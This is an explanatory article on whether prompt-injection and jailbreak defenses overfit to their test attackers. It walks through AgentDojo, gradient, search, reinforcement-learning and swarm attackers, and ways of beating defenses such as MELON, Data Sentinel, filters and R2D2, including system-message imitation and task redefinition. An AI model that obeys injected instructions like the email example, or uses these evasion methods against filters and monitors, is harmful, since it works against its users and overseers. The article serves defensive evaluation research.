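# Do prompt-security defenses overfit to the attackers who tested them?

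## Prompt attacks, defenses and the people and programs that test them

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies use these models to build assistants, called agents, that can read email, browse the web, edit files and pay bills. Each action an agent takes through other software is called a tool call. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever the tools return as one long sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The model processes an instruction inside an email through the same mechanism as an instruction from the user.

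Suppose a user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in. One new message is an advertisement containing a request for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user misses the deadline. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this scenario in a public contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In an indirect prompt injection like this one, a third party puts instructions where the model will read them, and the model follows them. In a direct prompt injection, the instructions arrive through the chat itself, for instance in a message that gets the assistant to reveal a PIN despite an instruction in the system prompt to keep it secret.

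In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules, whereas the fake advertisement was an attack on the user. For example, the developer of the same assistant forbids phishing emails, but a user gets the model to write a convincing one by presenting the request as a scene from a novel.

Developers usually call a defense effective once some group of attackers has tried and failed to break it. It is an open question whether the defense would also stop other attackers or has overfitted to the ones who tested it.

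### Defenses

The easiest defenses to deploy change the prompt and leave the model as it is. Spotlighting puts special delimiters around tool results and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

Training on attacks changes the model itself. Developers collect or generate attacks and adjust the model until it continues the user's task despite them. StruQ and Meta SecAlign used attack examples that their designers had prepared in advance. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from a separate attacker model, which had learned by competing against defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

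A filter is a second model, usually a small one, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Filters also block some harmless text by mistake. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of a set of ordinary tasks without a filter and 39% with one from the company Protect AI.

Hidden checks depend on something the attacker presumably doesn't know. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, Data Sentinel treats the text as an attack. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. A tool call that appears in both runs is very unlikely to have come from the user's request, so MELON treats it as the result of an injection.

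The last family of defenses restricts what the surrounding software lets the model do, without changing the model itself. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a simple version called the tool filter, in which the agent picks the tools its task requires before reading any outside text and loses access to the rest. An agent that has picked only "read email" cannot send any. More elaborate designs such as CaMeL fix the sequence of tool calls in advance, so that nothing in an email can add a step. The tool filter cannot stop an attack that needs only the tools the task requires, which was the case in 17% of *AgentDojo*'s test cases. A fixed plan does not stop the text of a hotel listing from persuading the agent to recommend that hotel, because the agent still makes only the calls it planned.

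### AgentDojo, the shared test bed

Many studies test these defenses in AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and fills them with invented emails, files, messages and accounts.

Each test case combines two tasks. The user task is an honest request, such as counting the day's appointments. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Within each setting, AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task. The workspace setting has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629. The attack text goes in a place an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email.

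After the agent stops, a short, ordinary program inspects the simulated world to check, for example, whether the email was sent or the money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo also includes an attack template called "Important message". It says that the attacker's task must come before the user's, and it addresses both the model and the user by name. In 2024 it succeeded in 47.7% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o. With either name wrong, the rate fell to about 23%. The template is a static attack, meaning that someone wrote it in advance and it is used unchanged against every target.

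The designers warned against treating AgentDojo as a fixed test and expected other researchers to add attacks. Those who did have mostly kept its tasks and replaced its attack template, but they have not all used the same tasks. Hofer and colleagues used 80 cases from all four settings, while Nasr and colleagues used 80 cases that excluded banking, so two results "on 80 AgentDojo cases" may come from different tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is another variant, which fixes some bugs in the tasks. AgentDojo remains in use. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a new filter on it and on AgentDyn, a more recent environment with longer tasks and outside text containing instructions the agent should follow.

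### Who does the attacking

A fixed list of attack texts takes few resources to run. It uses no information about the target and no reward, because the texts were written against earlier models and nobody revises them. Newer models often refuse these texts even without a defense. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the AgentDojo template succeeded in 0% of cases against an unprotected GPT-5 Mini, while an attack that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 75%. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a small example of a fixed text failing to reveal a defense's effect. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused a stock request to transfer $500 both with and without the paper's defense. After training against the model, an attacker program reworded the request and got the transfer from the undefended version but not from the defended one.

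Open competitions pay for results. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran had a $40,000 prize pool and drew about 272,000 attempts, or about 15 cents per attempt. Entrants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, the exact action they had to trigger and the agent's response, but not the model's real name. Scoring rules differ between contests and affect which attacks entrants produce. Most scenarios in the Dziemian contest required that the agent's final answer give no hint of the manipulation. Nasr and colleagues gave 5,000 points for a success, minus the length of the attack text, and paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. This gave entrants a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

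Paid experts are fewer and cost far more per attempt. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used seven experts, recruited through a specialist company, who worked 144 hours in total for about $20,000. They chose a task and a goal from a menu, wrote an attack, and read the model's response and the names and arguments of its tool calls before trying again. They submitted 2,894 attacks at about $7 each, and 386 worked against at least one model.

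Automated attackers differ mainly in how they choose the next attempt. Gradient attacks need the model's internal weights, which limits them to models that anyone can download. The best known, GCG, surrounds the attacker's request with a few dozen nonsense tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and uses the model's gradients, which measure how each change would shift the output, to decide which token to swap next. It tries to maximize the probability that the model begins its reply with a chosen sentence of agreement. This is only a proxy for a successful attack, because a model can agree and then make the wrong tool call. *Learning to Inject* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a reason jailbreak methods carry over badly to prompt injection. Hofer and colleagues found that one GCG run against one case took about 1.5 hours on a high-end H200 processor. They also replaced the gradient with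 random choices and did about as well, which suggests that access to the weights helps less than one might think.

Search attacks require only sending text to the target and reading its reply. One language model writes candidate attacks, another grades the target's response from 1 to 10, and the best candidates become the basis for the next round. TAP, the search method in Hofer and colleagues' comparison, took about 0.6 hours per run and succeeded in 45% of trials against the small open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for GCG. The grader is a weak point because only about half of the attacks it passed on that model had really worked. Fees for such programs can be modest. *AutoRISE* (2026), in which an agent develops jailbreak strategies, reports fees of $115.85 for two runs totaling about 15 hours, with more than half going to the judges.

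Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example. It received a reward when its final attack reached the goal and broke none of the rules about what an outsider could edit. It could usually read the user's latest message and the tool result it was going to alter, and it could query the defending model a limited number of times. It often also received the probabilities that model assigned to its words, which is more than most real attackers would get. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. A badly chosen reward can make such training useless. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers raised its score by repeating a string many times, which did not test the defense.

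The newest kind of attacker is a group of cooperating agents. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran eight teams of two agents against each scenario. Each agent could test 20 candidates, for a total of 320, and could read a leaderboard of the best candidates and notes from the other agents. The agents saw the target's response but, in most runs, not its private reasoning. A candidate earned 0.4 for triggering the right tool and the rest of the score for getting the tool's arguments right, so the agents could tell when a candidate was close to working.

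For these reasons, the number of attempts is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. On the same two processors, *AutoPI* (2026) ran about 100 attempts a minute with its own attacker and about 2 with a rival called PIMiner. It therefore counts the tokens that the model servers generate per attempt and compares attackers at equal totals. There is no equivalent token count for a person who thinks for an hour and types one message.

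### Two ways to count success

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

In a hypothetical test with ten scenarios and 100 attempts at each, three attempts succeed in the first scenario, two each in the second and third, and one each in the fourth, fifth and sixth. None succeed in the other four. The attack success rate (ASR) is 1% when calculated per attempt (10 of 1,000) and 60% when calculated as the share of scenarios broken at least once (six of ten).

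Real results also depend on whether successes are counted per trial or per case. Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 with two versions of TAP, one that tailored its text to each case and one that reused the same wrapping everywhere. The two versions had similar success rates per trial, at 4.5% and 4.7%. Over 24 trials per case, however, the tailored version broke about 14% of cases and the reusable one 30%.

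The count per scenario also depends on the attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which *p* is 1% and *k* is 392, so the chance is 98%. The 392 comes from an older jailbreak study on Llama 2, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method with 392 tries per request, and 31% for a rival method with one try per request.

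The attempt budget affects measured results for current models too. When Kurakin and colleagues used their agents to attack Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the safeguards outside the model switched off, the model resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after the full 320. Both figures are accurate, so a per-scenario rate is close to meaningless unless the budget is reported with it. Per-attempt rates also depend heavily on who made the attempts.

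In security, the worst case matters more than the average because an attacker needs only one text that works and can send it to every user of the same system. Adding weak attackers to a test lowers the average success rate across attempts, even though the defense is no stronger.

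## How to tell an overfitted defense from a weak test

Suppose the designers of a defense report that attacks succeed in 0% of scenarios, and another team's attacks later succeed in 95%. Those two percentages are consistent with three explanations. The defense may be overfitted, meaning that it stops the attackers its designers tried and few others. It may never have done anything, if the original attacks would also have failed against the model without the defense. Or it may work about as well as it ever did, and the second team is better at attacking.

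Attacker strength alone can produce a large drop in resistance. Kurakin and colleagues changed only the language model behind their swarm of attacking agents. With up to 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79% of scenarios when the agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and in 31% when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon. All seven models in the experiment, including open models from other companies, did worse against the stronger attacker, so the two figures don't show that Google fitted Gemini 3.7 Flash to weak attackers.

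### The four-number comparison

To separate the explanations, a tester needs four success rates: the model with the defense and without it, each against the tested attacker and against a new one. For either attacker, let *u* be the success rate without the defense and *d* the rate with it. The share of attacks that the defense removes is

*R* = 1 − *d* / *u*

and the overfitting gap is

*G* = *R*(tested attacker) − *R*(new attacker).

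A defense is overfitted to its attackers when *R* is high for the tested attacker and much lower for the new one. For example, the defense might cut the tested attacker's success rate from 40% to 2% and the new attacker's from 80% to 72%. *R* is then 95% for the tested attacker and 10% for the new one, a gap of 85 points. If the defense never did anything, *R* is zero for both attackers, even though the tested attacker might succeed in 2% of scenarios and the new one in 95%. If the new attacker is merely stronger, the defense might cut the tested attacker's success rate from 10% to 1% and the new attacker's from 90% to 9%. The new attacker succeeds nine times as often against the defended model, but *R* is 90% for both attackers, so the gap is zero.

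Summaries of experiments often leave out the undefended model. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defenses on Qwen3-4B. The success rate of the best attack on each defense averaged 21.7% with fixed attack texts and 41.8% with adaptive attackers. Their detailed results show that the best attack's success rate on the undefended model also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%. Overfitting can't explain that 11-point increase, because the model had no defense.

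The choice of test cases may explain part of both increases. He et al. ran the fixed texts on 420 AgentDojo cases but the adaptive attackers on only 40, which they picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. Ideally, all four numbers would come from the same scenarios. In experiments on *PIArena* (2026), a shared platform for testing prompt injection, defenses that worked on one benchmark often failed on others, so a tester who changes both the attacker and the tasks can't tell which change affected the result. The tester also has to run the same new attacker, with the same budget, against both versions of the model and let it adapt to each, because reusing the texts that broke the undefended model would make the attack static.

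Errors in judging whether attacks succeeded can create an apparent effect where none exists. If α is the true success rate, a judge that catches a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures will report *t*α + *f*(1 − α) on average. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but its mix of errors differs, so it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. If the first were a model without a defense and the second were the same model with one, *R* would be 23% even though the defense had no effect. AgentDojo's programmed checks largely avoid this problem, but most jailbreak tests rely on a judge.

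An agent can also resist attacks by doing nothing. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B on fake injections that always came at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo this could be the user's own request, and the agent then returned an empty answer. Attacks succeeded in 0% of cases, but the agent completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% before the training. When Chen and colleagues moved about half of the fake injections to the beginning, the agent completed 84.5% of the tasks and attacks succeeded in 1.9% of cases. The broken version would look better on the four numbers alone, so they need a fifth, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

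### A worked example from AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues published all of these numbers for several defenses in 2025. The tested attacker here is AgentDojo's "Important message" template. The new attacker is a search program with up to 800 queries per scenario. Each rate is the share of about 80 scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The last column gives the median number of queries the search needed, counting only the scenarios it broke. PIGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor are filters.

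| Defense and model | Static attack, without → with defense | Share removed | Search attack, without → with defense | Share removed | Gap | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 5% | 86% | 100% → 96% | 4% | 82 points | 14 → 37 |
| Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 28% | 7% | 100% → 99% | 1% | 6 points | 13 → 14 |
| PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 0% | 100% | 100% → 71% | 29% | 71 points | 13 → 46 |
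| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 0% | 100% | 100% → 89% | 11% | 89 points | 13 → 20 |
| Model Armor, Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 33% | 6% | 100% → 82% | 18% | −12 points | 14 → 22 |

By this measure, Meta SecAlign is clearly overfitted. It prevented most of the template's successes but almost none of the search program's. The template was not in its training data, though. Chen and colleagues trained the model on much simpler injections, mostly an unrelated instruction inserted into the data, and its resistance carried over to AgentDojo's template but not to the search program. Overfitting here concerns the attackers that designers test against, who may differ from the ones they train on.

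Spotlighting gave almost no protection against either attacker. The difference between 30% and 28% is about two of the 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues' summary makes this harder to see because it gives the impression that effective defenses collapsed. It reports that static attacks on the two prompt-based defenses succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios, while the search attack exceeded 95%. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model that the template broke in only 5% of scenarios without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection came from the model itself.

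PIGuard's effect partly carried over, but the filter also made the agent much less useful. With it on, the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74% to 39%, a relative drop of 47%, while the search program's successes fell by 29%. The two losses aren't strictly comparable, because the search program had hundreds of tries per scenario and the user had one. But a filter that blocks this readily will stop some attacks just by blocking a large share of everything it checks.

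A static test can also understate how well a defense works. Model Armor looked useless against the template but did somewhat better against the search program. GPT-5 Mini is a more extreme case because the template fails against it even without a defense. Every defense added to that model therefore scored a perfect 0%, which leaves *R* undefined (zero divided by zero) and means the static test could not detect any benefit from a defense. The search program's success rate stayed at 75% with Meta's filter PromptGuard but fell to 47% with Spotlighting, which had done nothing for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues note that results vary a lot between runs of the search, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

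### The ceiling problem

The search program broke the undefended Llama and Gemini models in every scenario. With up to 800 queries, it can become much less efficient and still succeed in all of them, so *R* is misleading near 100%.

A defense might lower every query's chance of success from 5% to 2%, whoever sends it. An attacker with one query per scenario would then lose 60% of its successes. An attacker with 100 queries would break 99% of the undefended scenarios and 87% of the defended ones, so it would lose only 13% of its successes. The gap is 47 points even though the defense reduced both attackers' success rate per query by the same factor.

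Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Each *R* in the table is a fair comparison by itself, since the attacker's budget is the same with and without the defense. The gap between the two *R* values is less fair because it subtracts a result obtained with up to 800 queries from one obtained with a single fixed text.

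When attacks almost always succeed eventually, a defense's benefit is mainly in how many queries they take. Meta SecAlign raised the median from 14 queries to 37, so the search program needed more than twice as many to reach nearly the same final success rate. Spotlighting raised it from 13 to 14. If every query had the same independent chance of success, a median of 14 would imply a chance of about 4.8% per query, and a median of 37 about 1.9%. By that measure, Meta SecAlign cuts the search program's success by roughly 60%, and its gap shrinks from 82 points to about 25. The same calculation leaves MELON with a gap of about 65 points. These estimates are crude because a search program adjusts its queries after failures and some scenarios are much harder than others.

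When many scenarios are never broken, the medians also make the attacker look more efficient than it was. PIGuard's median of 46 queries covers only the 71% of scenarios that the search program eventually broke. Within 46 queries, the program had broken half of that group, or about 36% of all scenarios, so breaking half of all scenarios must have taken more queries.

A cleaner solution is to compare attackers that do about equally well against the undefended model. A tester could stop the search program once it has broken as many undefended scenarios as the template does, then compare the two on the defended model. An experiment by He and colleagues comes close to this by accident. Attacks on the undefended Qwen3-4B succeeded in 33.3% of cases on average across five sets of fixed texts, and in 32.1% across six adaptive attackers. PIGuard removed 90% of the fixed-text successes and none of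 the adaptive ones, while Meta SecAlign removed 89% and 61%, respectively. Prompt sandwiching removed 49% of both, and Spotlighting removed 13% and 12%.

Prompt sandwiching gave modest protection that did not depend on the attacker. Meta SecAlign's gap was 28 points, close to the rough estimate from Nasr and colleagues' medians. Chen and colleagues' own tests also fall between the extremes. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of simple instructions without tools, Meta SecAlign's training cut the success of static attacks on Llama 3.3 70B from 95.7% to 0.5%, a 99% reduction, and that of the gradient attack GCG from 98.1% to 47.1%, a 52% reduction. It seems fair to call Meta SecAlign overfitted, but the 4% in the AgentDojo table probably understates how much of its effect survives a new attacker, though it still offers little protection against one who can make 800 queries.

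PIGuard's results differ in the other direction. It removed 29% of the search program's successes on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none of the adaptive successes on Qwen3-4B. An overfitting gap is therefore specific to the defense, the model and the two attackers tested, and a tester who changes any of them should expect a different number.

### Ordinary overfitting and where the likeness ends

A machine-learning model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples. The version of Llama that ignored the last instruction had overfitted to the position of the fake injections, which was an accident of how Chen and colleagues built the data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes a similar risk with subject matter. Models trained mostly on attack examples may cut short their reasoning on harmless science or mathematics questions, which look unlike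 anything in that training.

A defense can overfit without any training if its developer keeps reusing the same test. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings of a defensive prompt on 80 scenarios, and none of them has any effect. If the attack has an independent 30% chance of succeeding in each scenario, most wordings will show an attack success rate within about five points of 30%, but the lowest of the 20 rates will typically be around 20%. The developer keeps that wording and reports that it stops a third of attacks. On new scenarios, the rate goes back to 30%. Many teams have used AgentDojo's template since 2024, and readers see only the versions of a defense that its designers kept, so it is hard to say how much this kind of selection has affected published results.

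A fresh test set can show whether an ordinary classifier has overfitted. New photographs of cats come from the same source as the old ones, and nobody chose them after studying the classifier, so performance on them predicts performance in use. Meta SecAlign passed tests of roughly this kind. Chen and colleagues measured success rates below 10% on six benchmarks for static attacks that had not appeared in training. The search program still broke the model in 96% of scenarios.

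In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) contrast attacks on language models with earlier research on attacks against image classifiers. In the image research, the attacker could usually change each pixel only slightly, for example by at most 8 steps out of 255, so a program could search a defined set of attacks for the worst one. An attacker of a language model can send any text. Rando and colleagues also argue that a truly held-out test set hardly exists any more, because training data covers much of the internet. An attack template that has been public for years may be in that data, which is one possible reason the undefended GPT-5 Mini completely resisted AgentDojo's template.

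The larger difference is that attackers can study the defense before choosing what to send. Nasr and colleagues measured this effect with MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. Their search program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defense. When they gave it MELON's paper and implementation, it found texts that have a different effect during MELON's second, hidden run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

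## The view that published defenses are fitted to their tests

Nasr and colleagues think results like these are normal. They argue that most published defenses stop the attacks their designers tried but fail against an attacker who makes a serious effort. Two of the team, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had already argued this about image classifiers, and they see prompt attacks as the same problem with text instead of pixels.

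### The precedent in image classification

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier mislabels it. By 2017 attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had mostly failed, and some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors. They distinguished between an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how its designers built it but has no copy.

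Two of the detectors caught about 98% of the unaware attacker's altered images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. They succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more than before. Of the ten detectors, five gave no protection against an informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

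A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them disrupted the gradient that attack programs follow to find harmful alterations. The alterations still existed, but the usual programs couldn't find them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. One of the defenses resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers tested it against a small, fixed set of random patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy under attack. They dismissed an attack on a wider range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random changes, and accuracy fell to zero.

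Athalye and colleagues also said that the last test of any defense should be an adaptive attack, which someone builds with full knowledge of the defense after its design is final. They compared this attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning. If the designers change the defense after this test, they need a new attack.

The share of new defenses that their designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen recent defenses they picked, using simpler attacks than the designers had tried. Most of the defenses added no protection. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defense without working out how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate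 adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own.

One method did hold up when Athalye and colleagues tested it in 2018. Its designers had trained a classifier on worst-case alterations of images, recomputed throughout training. They reported that it labeled only 47% of small photographs correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower that figure.

### The argument

Proponents of this view argue that attackers act after the defense is built and can send any text, so new attacks will often be unlike the ones the developer collected.

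Known attacks share features that have little to do with why they work. For example, many give orders or claim to be urgent. A defense can stop all the known attacks by reacting to those features. In the decision rule that He and colleagues describe, the defense computes some features φ(*x*) of an incoming text *x* and blocks the text if φ(*x*) falls in a certain region. The rule doesn't check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, so an attacker needs only a new wording that still triggers the action and whose features fall outside the blocked region.

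If this view is right, a near-zero success rate for known attacks shows that a defense recognizes those attacks but predicts little about how it handles others. Nasr and colleagues go further and say that defenses with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

Testing can prove that a defense is breakable but not that it is unbreakable, since an untried attack might still work. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defense and, if they fail, to report that. They don't excuse a breakable defense because the attack takes a lot of computation, unless the amount is astronomical. In their view, a defense offers no real security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

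The argument depends most on the claim that defenses react to features that attacks don't need. An attack on an agent does need to make the agent take a particular action, so a defense that checks actions is less likely to be fitted to particular wording. The critics' case is strongest against defenses that classify a text by how it looks or by how a model reacts to it.

### Eight agent defenses

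In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) were the first to apply the rule to agents. They attacked eight defenses: three detectors, four changes to the agent's input and one form of extra training. The agents ran on Vicuna-7B and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, two small open models from before 2025. The tests used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark.

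Zhan and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the weights of both the agent and the defense. They mostly used GCG to add a string of tokens to the attacker's instruction, and they changed GCG's objective to suit each defense. Against a detector, for example, the string had to make the agent follow the instruction and make the detector classify the text as harmless. Another defense blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. GCG's strings are usually nonsense, which this defense would block, so they switched to a method that produces more readable strings.

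Each of these attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases, and much of their success came from the tailoring. When the filter for improbable text protected the Vicuna agent, ordinary GCG strings succeeded in 24% of cases and tailored strings in 76%. A trained detector flagged 61% of plain injections on the same agent but only 1% of the tailored ones.

It's harder to say how much protection the defenses lost. Without a defense, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The main comparison is between plain injections and optimized attacks on the same defended agent, so it doesn't show how well optimized attacks work on an agent without a defense. On the Llama agent, where plain injections rarely succeeded even without a defense, the rise to above 50% may be due mostly to the strength of GCG. Zhan and colleagues also left out the effect on ordinary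 tasks and did not test combinations of defenses.

### Twelve defenses, one from each family

Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, several of which ran on much stronger models. Their search program, used on all the AgentDojo defenses, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write eight new candidate attacks per round from a varied pool of earlier ones. Their reinforcement learning attacker got 32 sessions of five tries each per case, along with the methods section of the paper describing the defense. Attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of the twelve defenses, while most of the designers had reported rates near zero. Human competitors, as a group, also broke every scenario they attempted.

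Prompt sandwiching, a prompt-based defense, repeats the user's request on the assumption that an agent goes wrong because it loses sight of it. The attacks that beat this defense presented the attacker's task as a step that the request required, so repeating the request didn't help. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defense lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's template from 30% to 21% of scenarios and that of the search program from 100% to 95%, so it gave little protection even against the template. RPO, a prompt that its designers had optimized against known jailbreaks, did no better. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded in 98% of cases and a gradient attack in 96%.

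StruQ and Meta SecAlign assume that a model can learn from examples to treat incoming text as data. Many of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated messages from the system, which the training had not taught the models to distrust. StruQ measured whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase, and the reinforcement learning attacker later did so in every case.

Protect AI's filter is a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. It can work only if an attack is recognizable from its text alone. The search program found texts that read like routine office procedure and would have been harmless in another setting. With the filter in place on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded in 15% of scenarios and the search program in 90%. However, the program had access to the filter's confidence score, which few real attackers could see. Nasr and colleagues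 doubt that such a filter could catch these texts without blocking many more harmless ones.

Data Sentinel is the most interesting of the twelve because its designers trained it with adaptive attacks in mind instead of relying on fixed texts. They reported that it missed almost no attacks, including those by GCG. They assumed that a text that diverts the model from its task will also stop it from repeating a secret word. The reinforcement learning attacker got around this by redefining the task, so that the model seemed to be doing what the user had asked. In one test, the user wanted the model to judge the sentiment of a message and the attacker wanted it to detect spam, and in another the tasks were reversed. The model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy both times, about as well as with no defense. The attacker made almost no progress early in its training, then found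 a few partial successes and improved abruptly, so a team that stopped early would have reported a strong defense.

### R2D2, a model trained against one attack

An earlier case shows the problem more cleanly. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced the R2D2 training method in *HarmBench* (2024), a jailbreak benchmark. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on a pool of 180 attack texts that GCG kept revising as the model changed. After each revision, the training made GCG's target reply less likely and a refusal more likely. The closest undefended model is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model. The table gives the share of test cases in which each attack succeeded. PAIR is the simpler predecessor of the search method TAP.

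| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| Fixed jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| TAP, texts made for another model | 69.3% | 54.3% | 22% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

R2D2 removed nearly all of GCG's successes and almost none of TAP's, an overfitting gap of more than 80 points. Differences in attacker strength explain little of this gap, because all five attacks did about equally well against Zephyr. R2D2's designers acknowledged that the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG and wrote that broad protection might require training on several different attacks.

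Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, then got R2D2 to give harmful answers to all 50 of their test requests. Their standard method, a fixed template plus a string found by random search, had worked on only 12%. They noticed that R2D2 had learned to refuse one arrangement of text, a request followed by a string. A template with a different structure, which showed the model an example to imitate, worked on 90% of requests by itself and on all of them with random search. The same template did worse on Llama 2, where the standard method had worked on every request, so a tester who used only one of the templates would have misjudged one of the two models.

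### What an attacker has to know

Most of the critics' evidence concerns programs that send hundreds of queries to one defense. It shows that a determined attacker can succeed, which matters for security, but it might be of little use in predicting how the defense would fare against a different kind of attacker, such as a new crowd of people who have never heard of it.

The difference is clearest with MELON. Nasr and colleagues' search program broke every scenario on the undefended Llama 3.3 70B. Against MELON, it broke 76% of scenarios without information about the defense and 95% with it, so MELON stopped it in only 24% and 5% of scenarios respectively. MELON was not much use against the uninformed program, and giving the program information about MELON made the defense nearly useless. The uninformed program found its successful texts by chance, since some happened to work during the agent's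 real run but not during MELON's hidden one.

The uninformed program still had an advantage over a stranger, because it could send up to 800 queries per scenario to the protected model and learn from the replies. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests knowledge and feedback separately, on a defense for groups of AI agents that answer medical questions. Attacks that the defense's designers wrote with full knowledge of it succeeded in 19–52% of cases without the defense and 3–14% with it. An attacker that knew nothing about the defense, but could rewrite its text up to five times after seeing the system's answers, succeeded in 54–84% of cases without the defense and 27–35% with it. Feedback was the greater threat here, although some of the difference must come from the extra tries.

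R2D2 was tested against attackers who neither knew about it nor got feedback from it, with mixed results. Texts that TAP had developed for another model still succeeded 54.3% of the time, so a defense can fail against people who don't know it exists. Human-written jailbreaks mostly failed. One possible reason is that R2D2 also refused plain harmful requests far more often than Zephyr did, which would help against any text that leaves the request in plain words, whereas TAP rewords it.

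Carlini and Wagner's detectors are the extreme case, catching 98% of the unaware attacker's images and none of the informed attacker's. The critics can reply that one informed attacker can publish a text for everyone else to copy. That is a fair point about security, but an informed program's 95% success rate still doesn't predict how often strangers would succeed, and it's unclear how quickly a developer could block the published text.

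### How far the figures go

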